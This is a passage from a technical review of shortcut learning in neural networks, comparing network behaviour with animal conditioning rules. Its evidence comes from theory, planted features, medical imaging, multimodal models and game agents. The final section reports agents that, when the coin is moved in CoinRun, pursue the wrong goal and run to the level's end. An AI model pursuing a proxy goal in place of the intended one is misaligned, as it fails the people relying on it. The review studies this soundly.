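Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, dispute that large margins are the only major cause. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) measures how much a training step on one example changes the network's output on another. Lim and colleagues define features as the kernel's eigenfunctions, which are patterns in the network's output. In the kernel regime, the network learns these patterns independently of one another, and it learns those with larger eigenvalues faster.

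They analysed a linear network whose data fall into clusters. Examples that fit the shortcut form large clusters, and the exceptions form small ones. If the cluster centres are at right angles, each has its own eigenfunction. For a cluster that contains a fraction p of the examples and has its centre at distance m from zero,

eigenvalue = σ² + pm²

final weight = pm / (σ² + pm²),

where σ² is the average variance within clusters. (The weight is negative for clusters in the other class.)

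Suppose there are two large clusters with 45% of the examples each and two small ones with 5% each, all with m = 1. If σ² is 0.1, the final weights are 0.82 for the large clusters and 0.33 for the small ones. If σ² is 0.001, they are 0.998 and 0.98. So with squared error, the large clusters end up with much larger weights than the small ones only if examples vary considerably within clusters.

The large clusters hinder learning of the small ones because examples in the large clusters vary along the small clusters' directions in ways unrelated to the label, which makes those directions less reliable predictors. This differs from overshadowing because it doesn't require two cues to appear together, with one reducing the error available for learning about the other.

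Lim and colleagues then prove that, under an extremely strong spectral decoupling penalty, the ratios between the weights approach those produced by squared error. Squared error also favours the large clusters in their setting, so controlling the margin cannot remove the preference.

The two theories disagree less than they appear to, because Puli and colleagues' core feature has no variance within a class. If it varied around its values of 1 and −1 with a standard deviation of 0.3, it would still identify the class in more than 99.9% of cases, but training on squared error with plentiful data would give it a contribution of 0.80 and the shortcut 0.16. At a standard deviation of about 0.67, the two would contribute equally, even though the core feature alone would be right 93% of the time and the shortcut 90%.

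In these cases the shortcut helps fit the training labels because it compensates for variation in the core feature. Puli and colleagues excluded such cases to explain why networks use shortcuts that add no information. Lim and colleagues' result therefore limits how far the margin explanation extends to real pictures, whose core features do vary, but doesn't refute it.

The experiments used a small network with one hidden layer on handwritten digits and a pretrained 18-layer network on photographs. The term "availability" comes from Hermann and colleagues' 2024 work with planted features, but here it refers more narrowly to how closely a set of labels lines up with the kernel's top eigenvectors. The table gives the availability of the shortcut labels minus that of the true labels after 1,000 updates, with the spread over five runs. Patched-MNIST marks some digits with a small square in the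 corner.

| Loss | Waterbirds | CelebA | Colored MNIST | Patched-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.015 ± 0.045 | 0.020 ± 0.016 | 0.098 ± 0.013 | 0.016 ± 0.006 |
| Squared error | 0.018 ± 0.008 | 0.026 ± 0.009 | 0.083 ± 0.004 | 0.012 ± 0.005 |
| Spectral decoupling | 0.018 ± 0.006 | 0.016 ± 0.006 | 0.073 ± 0.022 | 0.014 ± 0.004 |

Every difference is positive, including those under the two losses that discourage large margins. But for the photographs, Lim and colleagues chose the shortcut labels by looking at the network's predictions. On Waterbirds, the shortcut label was "waterbird" only when a waterbird appeared against water, so it combined the core feature with the shortcut. Agreement with labels chosen this way is to be expected, and the network's predictions matched them only slightly more often than they matched the true labels (about 83% against 82%).

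The coloured digits provide better evidence. Colour matched the label in 95% of the training pictures and was uninformative in the test. The network classified about 92% of the test digits correctly under all three losses, compared with more than 98% when it trained on the original digits, which serve as a single-cue control. Margin control therefore didn't close the gap. However, Lim and colleagues tried only one penalty size here, and the test doesn't show whether the network learned less about shape or whether colour outweighed shape in its decisions.

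Another of their experiments shows that the starting weights matter. They trained the 18-layer network to distinguish cats from dogs when colour matched the label in 95% of the pictures. Starting from random weights, the network depended more on the colour shortcut, but after pretraining on ImageNet, which includes many cats and dogs, it depended more on the animals themselves. The two-path model would predict this if pretraining gave the core feature a large enough head start.

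### The order of learning

In the two-path model, the network first learns the feature whose path grows faster, and the other feature stalls as the shared error disappears. Removing the stronger feature would let the weaker one keep growing to λ. The kernel theory also predicts that the network learns shortcuts first. With squared error, however, a shortcut along a separate eigenfunction would not slow the learning of the core feature.

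The kernel theory also shows that clusters learned at very different speeds can end with nearly equal influence. In the example with four clusters, the network learns the large clusters 3.7 times as fast as the small ones when σ² is 0.1, and 8.8 times as fast when σ² is 0.001. Yet in the second case, all the clusters end with nearly equal weights.

The margin explanation describes the network at the end of training and doesn't specify the order in which it learns features. Networks often learn shortcuts early, and Puli and colleagues made their shortcut large so that their classifier would do the same. But they argue that an early preference for simple features can't explain why a better feature doesn't catch up later in training. Morwani and colleagues' theorem also describes only the network after convergence.

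Lim and colleagues found a case in which the first shortcut a network learned was not the most influential one. They shrank the birds in Waterbirds by 40% and trained a network from random weights. The network first classified every bird as a landbird, which was correct for most of the training set, and only later learned to use the background. Its final predictions matched the background more closely than the true labels.

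## Experiments with planted features

Researchers who build their own training data can choose which features predict the label, how reliably each does so and how hard each is to extract. They can also remove one feature and train a second network on the rest as a single-cue control. The experiments with coloured digits and brightened dogs described earlier are examples. In other experiments, the harder feature predicts the label at least as reliably as the easy one.

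### Networks that ignore a perfect predictor

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, trained networks on lists of 50 numbers, any one of which predicted the label perfectly. The first number was positive in one class and negative in the other, so a single threshold separated the classes. The classes alternated in five bands along each of the other 49, so separating them took four thresholds. The researchers rotated the data at random before training so that each number the network received mixed all 50 features.

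To find out which features a trained network used, the researchers shuffled one feature's values among the test examples and left the other features unchanged. This kept every value realistic but removed the feature's information about the label. They then scored how well the network's logits still separated the two classes, from 0.5 (chance) to 1 (perfect).

Shuffling the simple feature reduced the score to 0.5 in fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, while shuffling all 49 complex features left it at 1.0 and hardly changed the logits. The complex features therefore contributed almost nothing.

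When Shah and colleagues removed the simple feature, networks trained on the same number of examples used the complex features and reached 100% accuracy. This control shows that the simple feature had overshadowed them almost completely.

They found the same with pictures that showed a handwritten zero above a car or a handwritten one above a truck. Four standard deep networks classified the pictures by the digit, and shuffling the vehicles among the pictures did not change their logits. One of the four, GoogLeNet, reached 95.4% accuracy when it classified the vehicles alone.

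The Rescorla-Wagner rule would need extreme saliences to produce such a split. In one version of the experiment, the data had 249 complex features and one simple one, and a network with 2,000 hidden units still relied only on the simple one. For the simple feature to take 99% of λ under the rule, it would have to be about 25,000 times as salient as each of 249 equally salient complex features. A complex feature that weak would also take about 25,000 times as long to learn alone as the simple one, but Shah and colleagues deliberately chose complex features that networks learn quickly. The compounding growth in networks with separate paths is a more plausible explanation.

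They also proved a version of the result for a network with one hidden layer and fixed output weights. A single threshold on one input separates the classes, the classes form three alternating bands along another input, and the remaining inputs are noise. After a few training steps, the network classifies almost perfectly, but its weights on the three-band input have barely moved from their starting values. The proof uses the hinge loss, which stops all learning once the output is large enough, and by this point the output has almost reached that size.

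In a further experiment, the simple feature predicted less well than the complex ones. On 10% of examples it carried no information, so a network that relied on it alone could score at most 95%. The other 49 features, now with seven bands each, remained perfect predictors. Six fully connected networks scored between 94.0% and 94.9% on new examples and fell to chance when the researchers shuffled the simple feature. An extensive search over learning rates and other settings didn't help. Without the simple feature, the same networks reached 100%.

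This result is harder to reconcile with the Rescorla-Wagner rule, under which strength eventually shifts to the more reliable cue. The networks' accuracy on their training examples was between 98.4% and 99.9%, more than the simple feature allows, so they must have fitted most of the exceptions to it some other way. They probably memorised them, as the linear classifier did in Puli and colleagues' simulation. Memorising removes the error that would otherwise drive learning about the complex features.

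### Varying predictivity and availability separately

Counting thresholds measures difficulty for artificial numbers but not for properties such as texture or shape. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What Shapes Feature Representations?*, looked for a measure of difficulty in the network itself. They trained convolutional networks on images in which they controlled how shape, texture and colour related to the label.

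When two features predicted the label equally well, the networks mostly represented one of them. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2024) reports that this was typically the feature that a linear classifier could more easily read from the network before training. The networks sometimes preferred a less predictive feature that was linearly related to the label over a more predictive one that was not.

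Hermann and Lampinen also compared the internal activity of different networks. Networks that had learned to recognise both an easy and a hard feature were most similar to those that used only the easy one. Although this comparison includes networks trained on one feature, it doesn't measure overshadowing, because similar internal activity doesn't show how strongly a network would respond to the hard feature alone. Trained networks also resembled an untrained network more than they resembled networks trained on a different task. The starting weights therefore seem to have a lasting effect, as they do in the two-path model.

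According to the NeurIPS meta-review, a summary of the referees' opinions, the experiments in *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) did not control how difficult the features were. Hermann and colleagues did control difficulty, starting each example as two numbers, one for the core feature and one for the shortcut. The sign of each number matched the label at a chosen rate, called its predictivity, which was 90% for the core feature and between 50% and 90% for the shortcut. They then multiplied each number by its own scale factor and spread it across 100 inputs in a random direction. The ratio of the two scale factors set the features' relative availability.

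Each network was trained on 3,200 examples and tested on a grid of 900 points, including many where the two features disagreed. Reliance is 1 if the network's answers follow only the shortcut and −1 if they follow only the core feature. The shortcut bias is the network's reliance minus that of the best possible classifier.

The subtraction is necessary because even the best classifier partly uses the shortcut. With predictivities of 90% and 85%, and the correlation the researchers chose between the features, the best classifier gives the core feature about two and a half times as much weight as the shortcut.

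Linear models were nearly unbiased. Networks with just one hidden layer of nonlinear units were biased towards the more available feature, and deeper networks were more biased. If the shortcut was available enough, a network relied on it even when the other feature was more predictive.

The result for linear models is consistent with the earlier example, in which a tone twice as intense as a light took 80% of the strength. The tone and light always occurred together in the same proportions, so many splits of strength predicted the outcome perfectly. Hermann and colleagues' two features varied partly independently, so one combination of weights predicted best. Under the Rescorla-Wagner rule, scale would affect only how fast a learner reached that combination. The difference in speed could be very large, because the learning rate depends on the square of intensity. At the 64-fold ratio used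 in some of the experiments, a one-layer learner that stopped early would look strongly biased.

The bias in nonlinear networks is therefore the real departure from the rule. Hermann and colleagues give a theoretical account of it in the kernel regime. In a linear network, sensitivity to the two features does not depend on their scale. In a network of units that pass on only positive sums, the more influential feature is the one with the larger value of

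scale × distance between the class average and zero.

The second quantity rises with predictivity, from 1.04 for a feature that is right 85% of the time to 1.28 for one that is right 90% of the time. The model therefore relies more on the less predictive feature if that feature's scale is at least 24% larger. The theorem gives the direction of this bias but little indication of its size, because the difference first appears in the ninth derivative of the paper's measure and the proof approximates the kernel with a quadratic function.

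The researchers repeated the test with pictures of a circle and a square whose colours carried the two features. An 18-layer convolutional network relied more on the circle as its area grew. When the circle had four times the area of the square, the network was biased towards the circle even when it was less predictive. In Waterbirds pictures with conflicting birds and backgrounds, a similar network classified the birds more accurately after the researchers reduced the background's area or removed its colour.

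These comparisons use a calculated optimum as their standard, so none includes a single-cue control. They show that a network relies on the shortcut more than is optimal, but not that the shortcut reduced what the network learned about the core feature.

### Complex features kept for some subgroups

Networks neglect complex features less completely when the simple feature only partly determines the label. Du (2023), in *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks*, combined photographs of cars, cats, dogs and trucks with handwritten digits, and always used the subject of the photograph as the label. In training, the digit 1 appeared only with cars and cats, and the digit 2 only with dogs and trucks. The digit therefore narrowed four possible labels to two, and the network needed the photograph to choose between them.

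Du then tested the network, which also had 18 layers, on every combination. When the digit was 1, it classified 99.7% of images as "car" or "cat", whatever the photograph showed, and 99% of the dogs as cats. Its overall accuracy was about 49%, compared with 87.8% for a control network trained on the photographs alone. But it still distinguished animals from vehicles 96.8% of the time, close to the control's 98.3%.

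A shared prediction error explains this pattern well. The digit always separated cats from dogs in training, so little error remained to drive learning about how they differ in appearance. The full error remained for telling cats from cars, because the digit never separated them.

Du varied which feature determined the label and repeated the experiment, replacing the digits with small white patches and the photographs with digits. The table's third column shows how consistently the network used the harder feature within the groups set by the easier one, where 0% is chance. The last column shows accuracy when the test combined the features freely.

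| Easier and harder feature | Label follows | Use of harder feature | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, photographs | Photographs | 94% | 49% |
| Digits, photographs | Digits | 1% | 99% |
| Patches, digits | Digits | 78% | 50% |
| Patches, digits | Patches | 0% | 100% |

The network ignored the harder feature when the easier one was sufficient, as in Shah and colleagues' pictures, and used both when it was not. Du found three levels of the same hierarchy with patches, digits and photographs together.

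The network learned more than its 49% accuracy suggests. In half the test pictures, the digit had never appeared with the correct class in training, so the network could have misclassified these pictures because of the digit even if it had learned to distinguish dogs from cats. Retraining only the last layer raised accuracy to 68%, which suggests that the network had learned only part of the distinction.

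### More data and the switch to complex features

If a complex feature predicts better than a shortcut, more training data can move a network from one to the other. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, predicted when this should happen. They treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels. A description has to specify a rule and then correct the rule's mistakes, so for N examples its length is

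cost of the rule + N × average loss per example.

A simple shortcut has a low fixed cost but a higher loss on every example. The complex feature becomes the better choice when N exceeds

difference in cost ÷ difference in average loss.

Suppose the complex feature takes 1,000 more bits to encode than the shortcut and predicts perfectly. If the shortcut is right 75% of the time, its average loss is 0.81 bits per example, and the learner switches to the complex feature after about 1,230 examples. If the shortcut is right 90% of the time, the loss is 0.47 bits and the switch happens after about 2,130. If the shortcut is also perfect, the learner never switches, however much data it sees, because the two features have the same loss.

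This helps explain Shah and colleagues' results. Networks should favor the perfect simple feature at any sample size. The unreliable simple feature gave no information on 10% of examples, a loss of only 0.1 bits per example. Switching to the complex features would therefore take ten examples for every extra bit they require, possibly far more examples than the networks needed to learn those features alone.

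Marty and colleagues measured how hard each feature was to learn on its own before testing the features together. They trained networks on increasingly large samples in which they had shuffled all features except the one being measured. At each sample size, they recorded how much worse the network predicted new examples than the finished network did, then added up these differences. The total is low for a feature that a network can learn from few examples. This single-cue control provides both a baseline and a prediction for the combined test.

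Fully connected networks with two hidden layers of 256 units were trained to decide whether a handwritten digit was at least 5. Training at each sample size continued until the network stopped improving. In one setting, the digit's shape always gave the right answer, while its colour agreed with the label 75% of the time. The networks relied on colour when they had few examples and on shape when they had many.

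In another setting, more data made the networks less robust. Shape predicted the correct label 85% of the time. Colour alone was uninformative, but a column of pixels at the edge of the picture indicated which of two colour codes applied. To use this column, a network had to memorise 100 patterns. Reliance on shape peaked at intermediate sample sizes. With more data, the networks relied instead on colour combined with the memorised patterns, a strategy that would fail on new patterns. Marty and colleagues suggest that limiting the data could sometimes protect a network from such complex but unreliable features.

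Across all settings, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. However, the theory predicts an abrupt switch, whereas the networks changed gradually and used both features near the switching point. The experiments covered only small networks because measuring a feature's cost requires training many networks from scratch.

### Whether fixed saliences can predict the switch

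The Rescorla-Wagner rule also predicts that learning will shift from a salient but unreliable cue to a reliable one. Suppose the outcome and two cues, colour and shape, each take values of +1 or −1. Colour matches the outcome on 75% of trials and has a salience of 0.4, while shape always matches it and has a salience of 0.01. On average, colour has the greater strength until about trial 54, when shape overtakes it. Shape eventually gains all the strength. If colour matches on 90% of trials instead, shape overtakes it at about trial 162.

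A rule with fixed saliences correctly predicts that a more reliable shortcut lasts longer, but it predicts a larger increase than the compression theory does. Raising the shortcut's reliability from 75% to 90% triples the delay under the rule but multiplies it by only 1.7 under the theory.

A larger problem is that the Rescorla-Wagner rule's predictions depend on the number of trials, while Marty and colleagues varied the number of distinct examples. If a learner following the rule repeated the same examples until it stopped improving, it would come to rely on shape at almost any sample size. The exception is when colour matches every label in the sample, which has only a 0.3% chance of happening with 20 examples. The rule therefore can't predict a switch that depends on the number of distinct examples, at least if shape is a single cue.

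For a network, shape is a pattern across many pixels, and the network has to learn from examples which patterns matter. With too few examples, it won't recognise new handwriting. If the rule had a separate cue for each pixel, the number of examples would matter, but shape would then have no single salience to hold fixed. Trial-by-trial competition may still contribute to the switch, since networks with more examples probably also trained for more steps.

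In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) separated availability from predictiveness using parity features. Each feature is a string of bits, about half of which matter. The label depends on whether the number of ones among the relevant bits is odd or even, and the network has to learn which bits are relevant. Longer strings make the feature less available, and random errors make it less predictive.

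Paren trained a small fully connected network and a small transformer. The fully connected network improved steadily with more data. From 8,000 examples it could reliably learn a 16-bit feature, and from ten times as many it could learn one of 22 bits. The transformer often got worse when it had more distinct examples but the same number of training steps, as its test accuracy shows:

| Distinct examples | 16 bits, 10,000 steps | 18 bits, 10,000 steps | 18 bits, steps in proportion to data |
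|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 90.2% | 53.7% | 49.4% |
| 8,000 | 100% | 75.7% | 70.5% |
| 24,000 | 99.6% | 54.9% | 61.0% |
| 80,000 | 73.6% | 50.1% | 100% |
| New examples at every step | 50.1% | 50.0% | not tested |

The transformer failed with abundant data because it learned too slowly, and its accuracy was near chance even on the training examples. When the number of training steps grew in proportion to the data, it could learn longer features from larger samples. More data helps a network learn a complex feature only if training lasts long enough.

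With 16-bit strings, the transformer learned the general rule from repeated examples but learned nothing from new ones. A Rescorla-Wagner learner with a configural cue for every string would do the opposite. Over 10,000 steps of 256 new examples each, this learner would see each of the 65,536 possible strings about 39 times and could learn them all. If it were trained on 8,000 repeated examples instead, it would learn about one string in eight and have to guess the others.

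Paren also trained the networks on competing features. In one test, an 8-bit feature was right 85% of the time, while the length and predictivity of a second feature varied. With at least 80,000 examples, and proportionally more steps for the transformer, both networks learned to use the more predictive feature in every combination.

A test with six features seems at first to show overshadowing. Five weak features were right 60% of the time, and one strong feature was always right. Both networks could learn a 16-bit feature from 8,000 examples when it was the only feature. But they struggled to learn a strong feature of 10 bits or more alongside weak features of four or six bits each, even with ten times as many training steps.

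But the easiest weak features interfered least. When they had only two bits each, the networks failed only once the strong feature reached 14 bits. If competition for a shared error were the main cause, these features should have interfered most. Longer weak features may have interfered simply by adding more bits to search through. A control with the same number of uninformative bits would help distinguish the two explanations.

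### Availability and salience

Explanations that appeal to availability in networks can be circular in the same way as those that appeal to salience in animals. A psychologist may say that a tone overshadowed a light because it was more salient, and then cite the overshadowing as evidence of its salience. Hermann and colleagues define availability by the factors that make a network use a feature more than its statistics would justify, so availability can explain this heavy use only if there is separate evidence for availability.

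To avoid this, researchers have to establish availability without relying on how the network behaves when the features compete. Only some of the planted-feature studies did so.

| Study | Basis for availability | Established independently? | Single-cue control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues, bands | Number of thresholds | Yes, by design | Yes |
| Shah and colleagues, pictures | Digits presumed simpler than vehicles | No | Yes, for vehicles |
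| Hermann and Lampinen | Ease of reading the feature from an untrained network | Yes, measured | For internal activity only |
| Hermann and colleagues, artificial data | Scale or area | Yes, by design | No |
| Hermann and colleagues, Waterbirds | Excess reliance on the background | No, though later tests altered the background | No |
| Du | Which feature the network followed | No | Yes, for photographs |
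| Marty and colleagues | Cost of learning the feature alone | Yes, measured | Yes |
| Paren | Number of bits | Yes, by design | Yes, but with different inputs and training lengths |

Setting a property by design avoids circularity but doesn't prove that the property makes a feature harder for a particular network to learn. Training the network on that feature alone can test this. Paren's single-feature runs showed that longer strings were generally harder for both networks, but also that no single number describes a feature's availability. The transformer was more sensitive than the fully connected network to string length and less sensitive to label errors. It also had about 35 times as many parameters and different training settings, so its architecture may not be the only reason for these differences. Whether the transformer could learn a given string at all depended on the number of examples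 and training steps.

The measure used by Marty and colleagues is the closest counterpart to estimating salience from single-cue training. Under the Rescorla-Wagner rule, the errors on successive trials with one cue add up to λ divided by the cue's learning rate. In the earlier example, where λ is 1, the total is 2.5 for the tone and 10 for the light. A less salient cue therefore has a higher total, just as a less available feature does.

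Even a good single-cue measure may not predict how much each of two competing features will control the answer. In the two-path model, single-cue learning curves greatly underestimated the overshadowing because a small early advantage compounds when the features compete. Marty and colleagues predicted which feature would dominate at each sample size, which is easier than predicting each feature's exact share.

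Availability can also change with experience. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining lets a network adopt complex features with less data. Lim and colleagues' results with cats and dogs fit this suggestion, since pretraining on ImageNet made the network rely less on colour. Similarly, the people who had learned that characters predicted a shock then learned more about new characters than about new colours. In both cases, estimating salience before the earlier training would have led to the wrong prediction.

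## Observations in natural data and in reward-trained agents

Researchers can seldom remove one competing feature from natural data and train a second network on the rest. Studies of natural data have therefore found many networks that rely on shortcuts, but few include single-cue controls. Networks that take several kinds of input are an exception, because researchers can, for example, train a copy on a video's images without its sound.

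### Hospital markers in chest X-rays

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, trained networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from two hospitals, Mount Sinai in New York and the clinical centre of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They then tested the networks on X-rays from Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays and 1.2% of the NIH ones, so any feature of an image that identified the hospital also helped predict the disease.

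The researchers scored each network by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without. Guessing gives 0.5. The network trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on new X-rays from those hospitals but only 0.815 on the Indiana ones. Ranking the two hospitals' X-rays by hospital alone gives 0.861. A separate network could identify which of the two hospitals an X-ray came from with more than 99.9% accuracy. One clue was a metal token that technicians place at the edge of the picture to mark left or right, but most other parts of the picture also revealed the hospital.

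*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* tested such tokens directly by swapping them between X-rays of patients with and without COVID-19. This changed the networks' predictions more than swapping random patches of the same size, which controlled for the unfamiliar look of an edited image.

These results show that networks used the hospital markers. To find out whether the markers also reduced learning about the lungs, one can test within a single hospital, where knowing the hospital doesn't help to rank the patients. Zech and colleagues' scores allow this comparison:

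| Test X-rays | Network trained on both hospitals | Network trained on that hospital alone |
|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | 0.805 | 0.802 |
| NIH | 0.733 | 0.750 |

The networks trained on one hospital serve as controls, because the hospital could not predict pneumonia in their training data. The network trained on both hospitals did about as well, so there is little sign of overshadowing. But that network also had more training data, which could have hidden the effect.

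In a second experiment, every training set had 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, but the researchers varied the share of cases from each hospital. With equal rates, the network scored 0.739 on the two hospitals and 0.732 on Indiana. With rates of 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it scored 0.899 on the two hospitals and 0.641 on Indiana.

The drop on Indiana from 0.732 to 0.641 could be overshadowing or chance, since Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia and the confidence intervals overlap (0.645 to 0.819 and 0.552 to 0.730). The score of 0.899 also implies that the second network had learned a good deal besides the hospital. In about 47% of the pairs used to calculate this AUC, both patients came from the same hospital. Even if the network ranked all the other pairs correctly, it must have ranked about 79% of the same-hospital pairs correctly to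 reach 0.899. A network trained on all the Mount Sinai data ranked 80% of pairs correctly at that hospital.

Other markers within Mount Sinai, such as the type of scanner, may account for part of the 79%, but the poor score on Indiana may have more to do with how the network weighted its features. If some Indiana X-rays looked more like Mount Sinai's than other Indiana X-rays did, the network would have rated those patients as sicker regardless of what their lungs showed.

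### Answers that don't depend on the picture

A vision-language model that answers questions about pictures can draw on the wording of the question as well as the picture. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. Two models received only the text, and one of them scored 55.3%, higher than two of the five that also received the X-ray. The same text-only model scored 91.8% on 452 questions where the finding was always present, mostly because it tended to answer yes.

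The researchers then kept each question but replaced the X-ray with another patient's, for which the opposite answer was correct. One model answered yes to everything, so its answers did not change. Three others changed roughly half of the answers they had originally got right and kept the rest, which were now wrong.

Swapping the X-ray can't alone show how much the models relied on the question's wording, because a system can also keep its answer when it misreads the new X-ray. Lotfinia and colleagues also tested a classifier that used only the X-ray, and it kept about 40% of its answers after the swap.

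The image-only classifier was also better than the three models at detecting whether a finding was present. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on present and absent findings, was 68.5%, while the weakest of the three scored 62.3%. But it isn't a single-cue control for them, because its design and training differ from theirs. A proper control would be the same model trained on the images without informative text.

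Reliance on images also varies by model and exam. In *JMed48k*, Xun, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models on Japanese licensing exams for health professions. Removing the images lowered proprietary models' scores by 5.7 percentage points on questions for physicians and 39.8 on questions for public health nurses. Models built for medicine used the images less. *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?* (2025) reports that most of the four leading models it tested stayed surprisingly accurate on 60 Italian cases when given the wrong images.

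In text-only models, the grammatical structure of a sentence can act as a shortcut. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, give the example of a model that answers "France" to both "Where is Paris located?" and "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which keeps the order of the parts of speech but makes no sense. They tested models on existing tasks by moving sentence patterns from one task to another. On Sentiment140, a task of classifying the mood of tweets, the open model OLMo-2-7B scored 0.85 when the instructions were reworded in the task's usual pattern and 0.48 when they followed a pattern from another task. On a task about the logical relation between two sentences, its score fell from 0.61 to 0.46. Llama-4-Maverick's scores barely changed on either task.

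OLMo had also learned about meaning. When the researchers kept the usual Sentiment140 pattern but substituted words with opposite meanings, the model gave the original answer much less often (0.46). To find out whether it would have learned more about meaning without the helpful patterns, researchers would need to train a second model on the same tasks with the patterns shuffled among them.

### Sound with video, text with images

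Wang, Tran and Feiszli (2019), in *What Makes Training Multi-modal Classification Networks Hard?*, trained networks to recognise 400 human actions in short videos. Each kind of input had its own encoder, a subnetwork that turns the input into features, and a shared classifier combined the features. A network with several inputs could always match the best single-input network by ignoring the rest. In practice it did worse:

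| Inputs | Accuracy, trained together | Accuracy of the best input, trained alone |
|---|---|---|
| Video and sound | 71.4% | 72.6% (video) |
| Video and optical flow (the motion between frames) | 71.3% | 72.6% (video) |
| Optical flow and sound | 58.3% | 62.1% (optical flow) |
| All three | 70.0% | 72.6% (video) |

This effect differs from overshadowing, which weakens the response to one cue tested alone. Under the Rescorla-Wagner rule, a compound's total strength still reaches λ however it is divided among the elements, so competition by itself shouldn't make the combined prediction worse.

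Wang and colleagues attribute the result to overfitting. The network with video and sound fitted its training examples better than the video network but did worse on new ones, and overfitting was worst for sound. A shared error might still contribute, because if the sound encoder memorises training examples, it removes error that would otherwise train the video encoder. Similarly, in Puli and colleagues' simulation, memorising noise let the network keep relying on the shortcut.

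If that were the main problem, giving each encoder its own loss should help. But with equally weighted separate losses, accuracy was 70.8%, slightly below the 71.7% for ordinary joint training in the same comparison. Accuracy rose to 74.7% when the researchers weighted the losses according to how much each input overfitted, which gave 63% of the weight to the video loss and only 1% to the sound loss.

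Joint training doesn't always reduce accuracy. On a set of videos labelled by the sounds in them, the joint network scored 36.5 on a standard measure of precision, compared with 29.1 for sound alone and 22.1 for video alone. This result doesn't rule out overshadowing, because a network that has partly learned two inputs can outperform one that has fully learned a single input.

In *Modality Competition*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2022) trained a network to classify items from pictures and text, then froze its image and text encoders and used each in a separate single-input classifier. Each did worse than an encoder trained only on that type of input. For some classes, including "fabric" and "business", the image encoder's accuracy was zero, although a network trained only on images classified some items in those classes correctly.

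Since each classifier had only one input, the other input couldn't have outweighed it in the classifier's prediction. The experiment is therefore closer to a test of overshadowing than most work on natural data. The typical loss is probably less severe than the complete failures, because the researchers compared the classes on which text and images differed most.

Huang and colleagues also proved that such competition can occur in a simplified network with one hidden layer per input. When the network is trained on one input, it learns that input well and makes mistakes only on the few examples where the input is uninformative. When it is trained on both, it learns each class mainly from one input, while the weights for the other input stay close to their small random starting values.

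The result depends on how the hidden units respond to weak signals. Early in training, each feature grows at a rate proportional to at least the square of its size, whereas in the two-path network described earlier, the rate was proportional only to the size. Suppose two equally strong features start at 0.0011 and 0.001, and each grows at a rate equal to its square. When the first reaches 1, the second is still at 0.011. In the two-path network, the first would have stayed 10% ahead. Gradient starvation then keeps the second feature from catching up.

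The outcome therefore depends on chance as well as salience. The input with the stronger signal usually wins, but the proof shows that the weaker one has some probability of winning even when the difference is large. Under the Rescorla-Wagner rule, by contrast, the less salient of two cues cannot win if both start with no associative strength and always appear together.

The theorem guarantees less than the paper suggests. It shows that with K classes, a losing encoder's error is at least 1/K, which the paper compares to random guessing. But random guessing has an error of 1 − 1/K. With 100 classes, the theorem guarantees an error of at least 1%, the same as getting every example of one class wrong, whereas guessing would be wrong 99% of the time.

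Researchers are still looking for ways to balance the inputs, as in *Balancing Multimodal Learning via Functional Progress* (2026). The shrinking image gradients in *Beyond the Aggregation Dilemma*, described earlier, suggest that a stronger input can still starve a weaker one of gradient in recent networks.

### Prediction errors across time

The Rescorla-Wagner rule treats each trial as a single moment, but an agent in a game may have to act hundreds of times before it receives a reward. Temporal-difference learning, which Sutton and Barto applied to conditioning in 1987, extends the prediction error to such cases by comparing successive predictions. At each step, the error is

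r + γV(next) − V(now).

Here r is the reward at the end of the step, V(now) is the summed strength of the cues present now, and V(next) is the same sum one step later. The discount factor γ, slightly below 1, makes distant rewards count for less. The rule changes the strength of every cue present now in proportion to this error. If the trial ends after one step, V(next) is zero and the error becomes r − V(now), which is the Rescorla-Wagner error with r in place of λ.

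With this error, cues can compete through their timing. Suppose a light comes on, a tone joins it one step later, and food worth 1 follows after another step. When both cues are on, their strengths must add up to 1. When only the light is on, its strength must equal γ times that sum. A tone trained alone would reach 1, but here, if γ is 0.9, the light ends at 0.9 and the tone at 0.1, however salient the tone is, because the light came first.

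Many game-playing agents combine a critic, which predicts future reward, with an actor, which chooses actions. The actor becomes more likely to repeat actions that turn out better than the critic predicted. Once the critic predicts a reward accurately, both have little left to learn from that reward, regardless of which cues the critic uses.

### The coin at the end of the level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained reinforcement learning agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin, which during training always lay beside a wall at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents still avoided the dangers but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. The researchers call this goal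 misgeneralization, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem, and more randomisation reduced it further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to collect them wherever they were. Maze agents needed more variety in training. When the cheese was always in the top right corner, they learned to go to that corner, and they kept relying on location until the cheese could appear across quite a large region.

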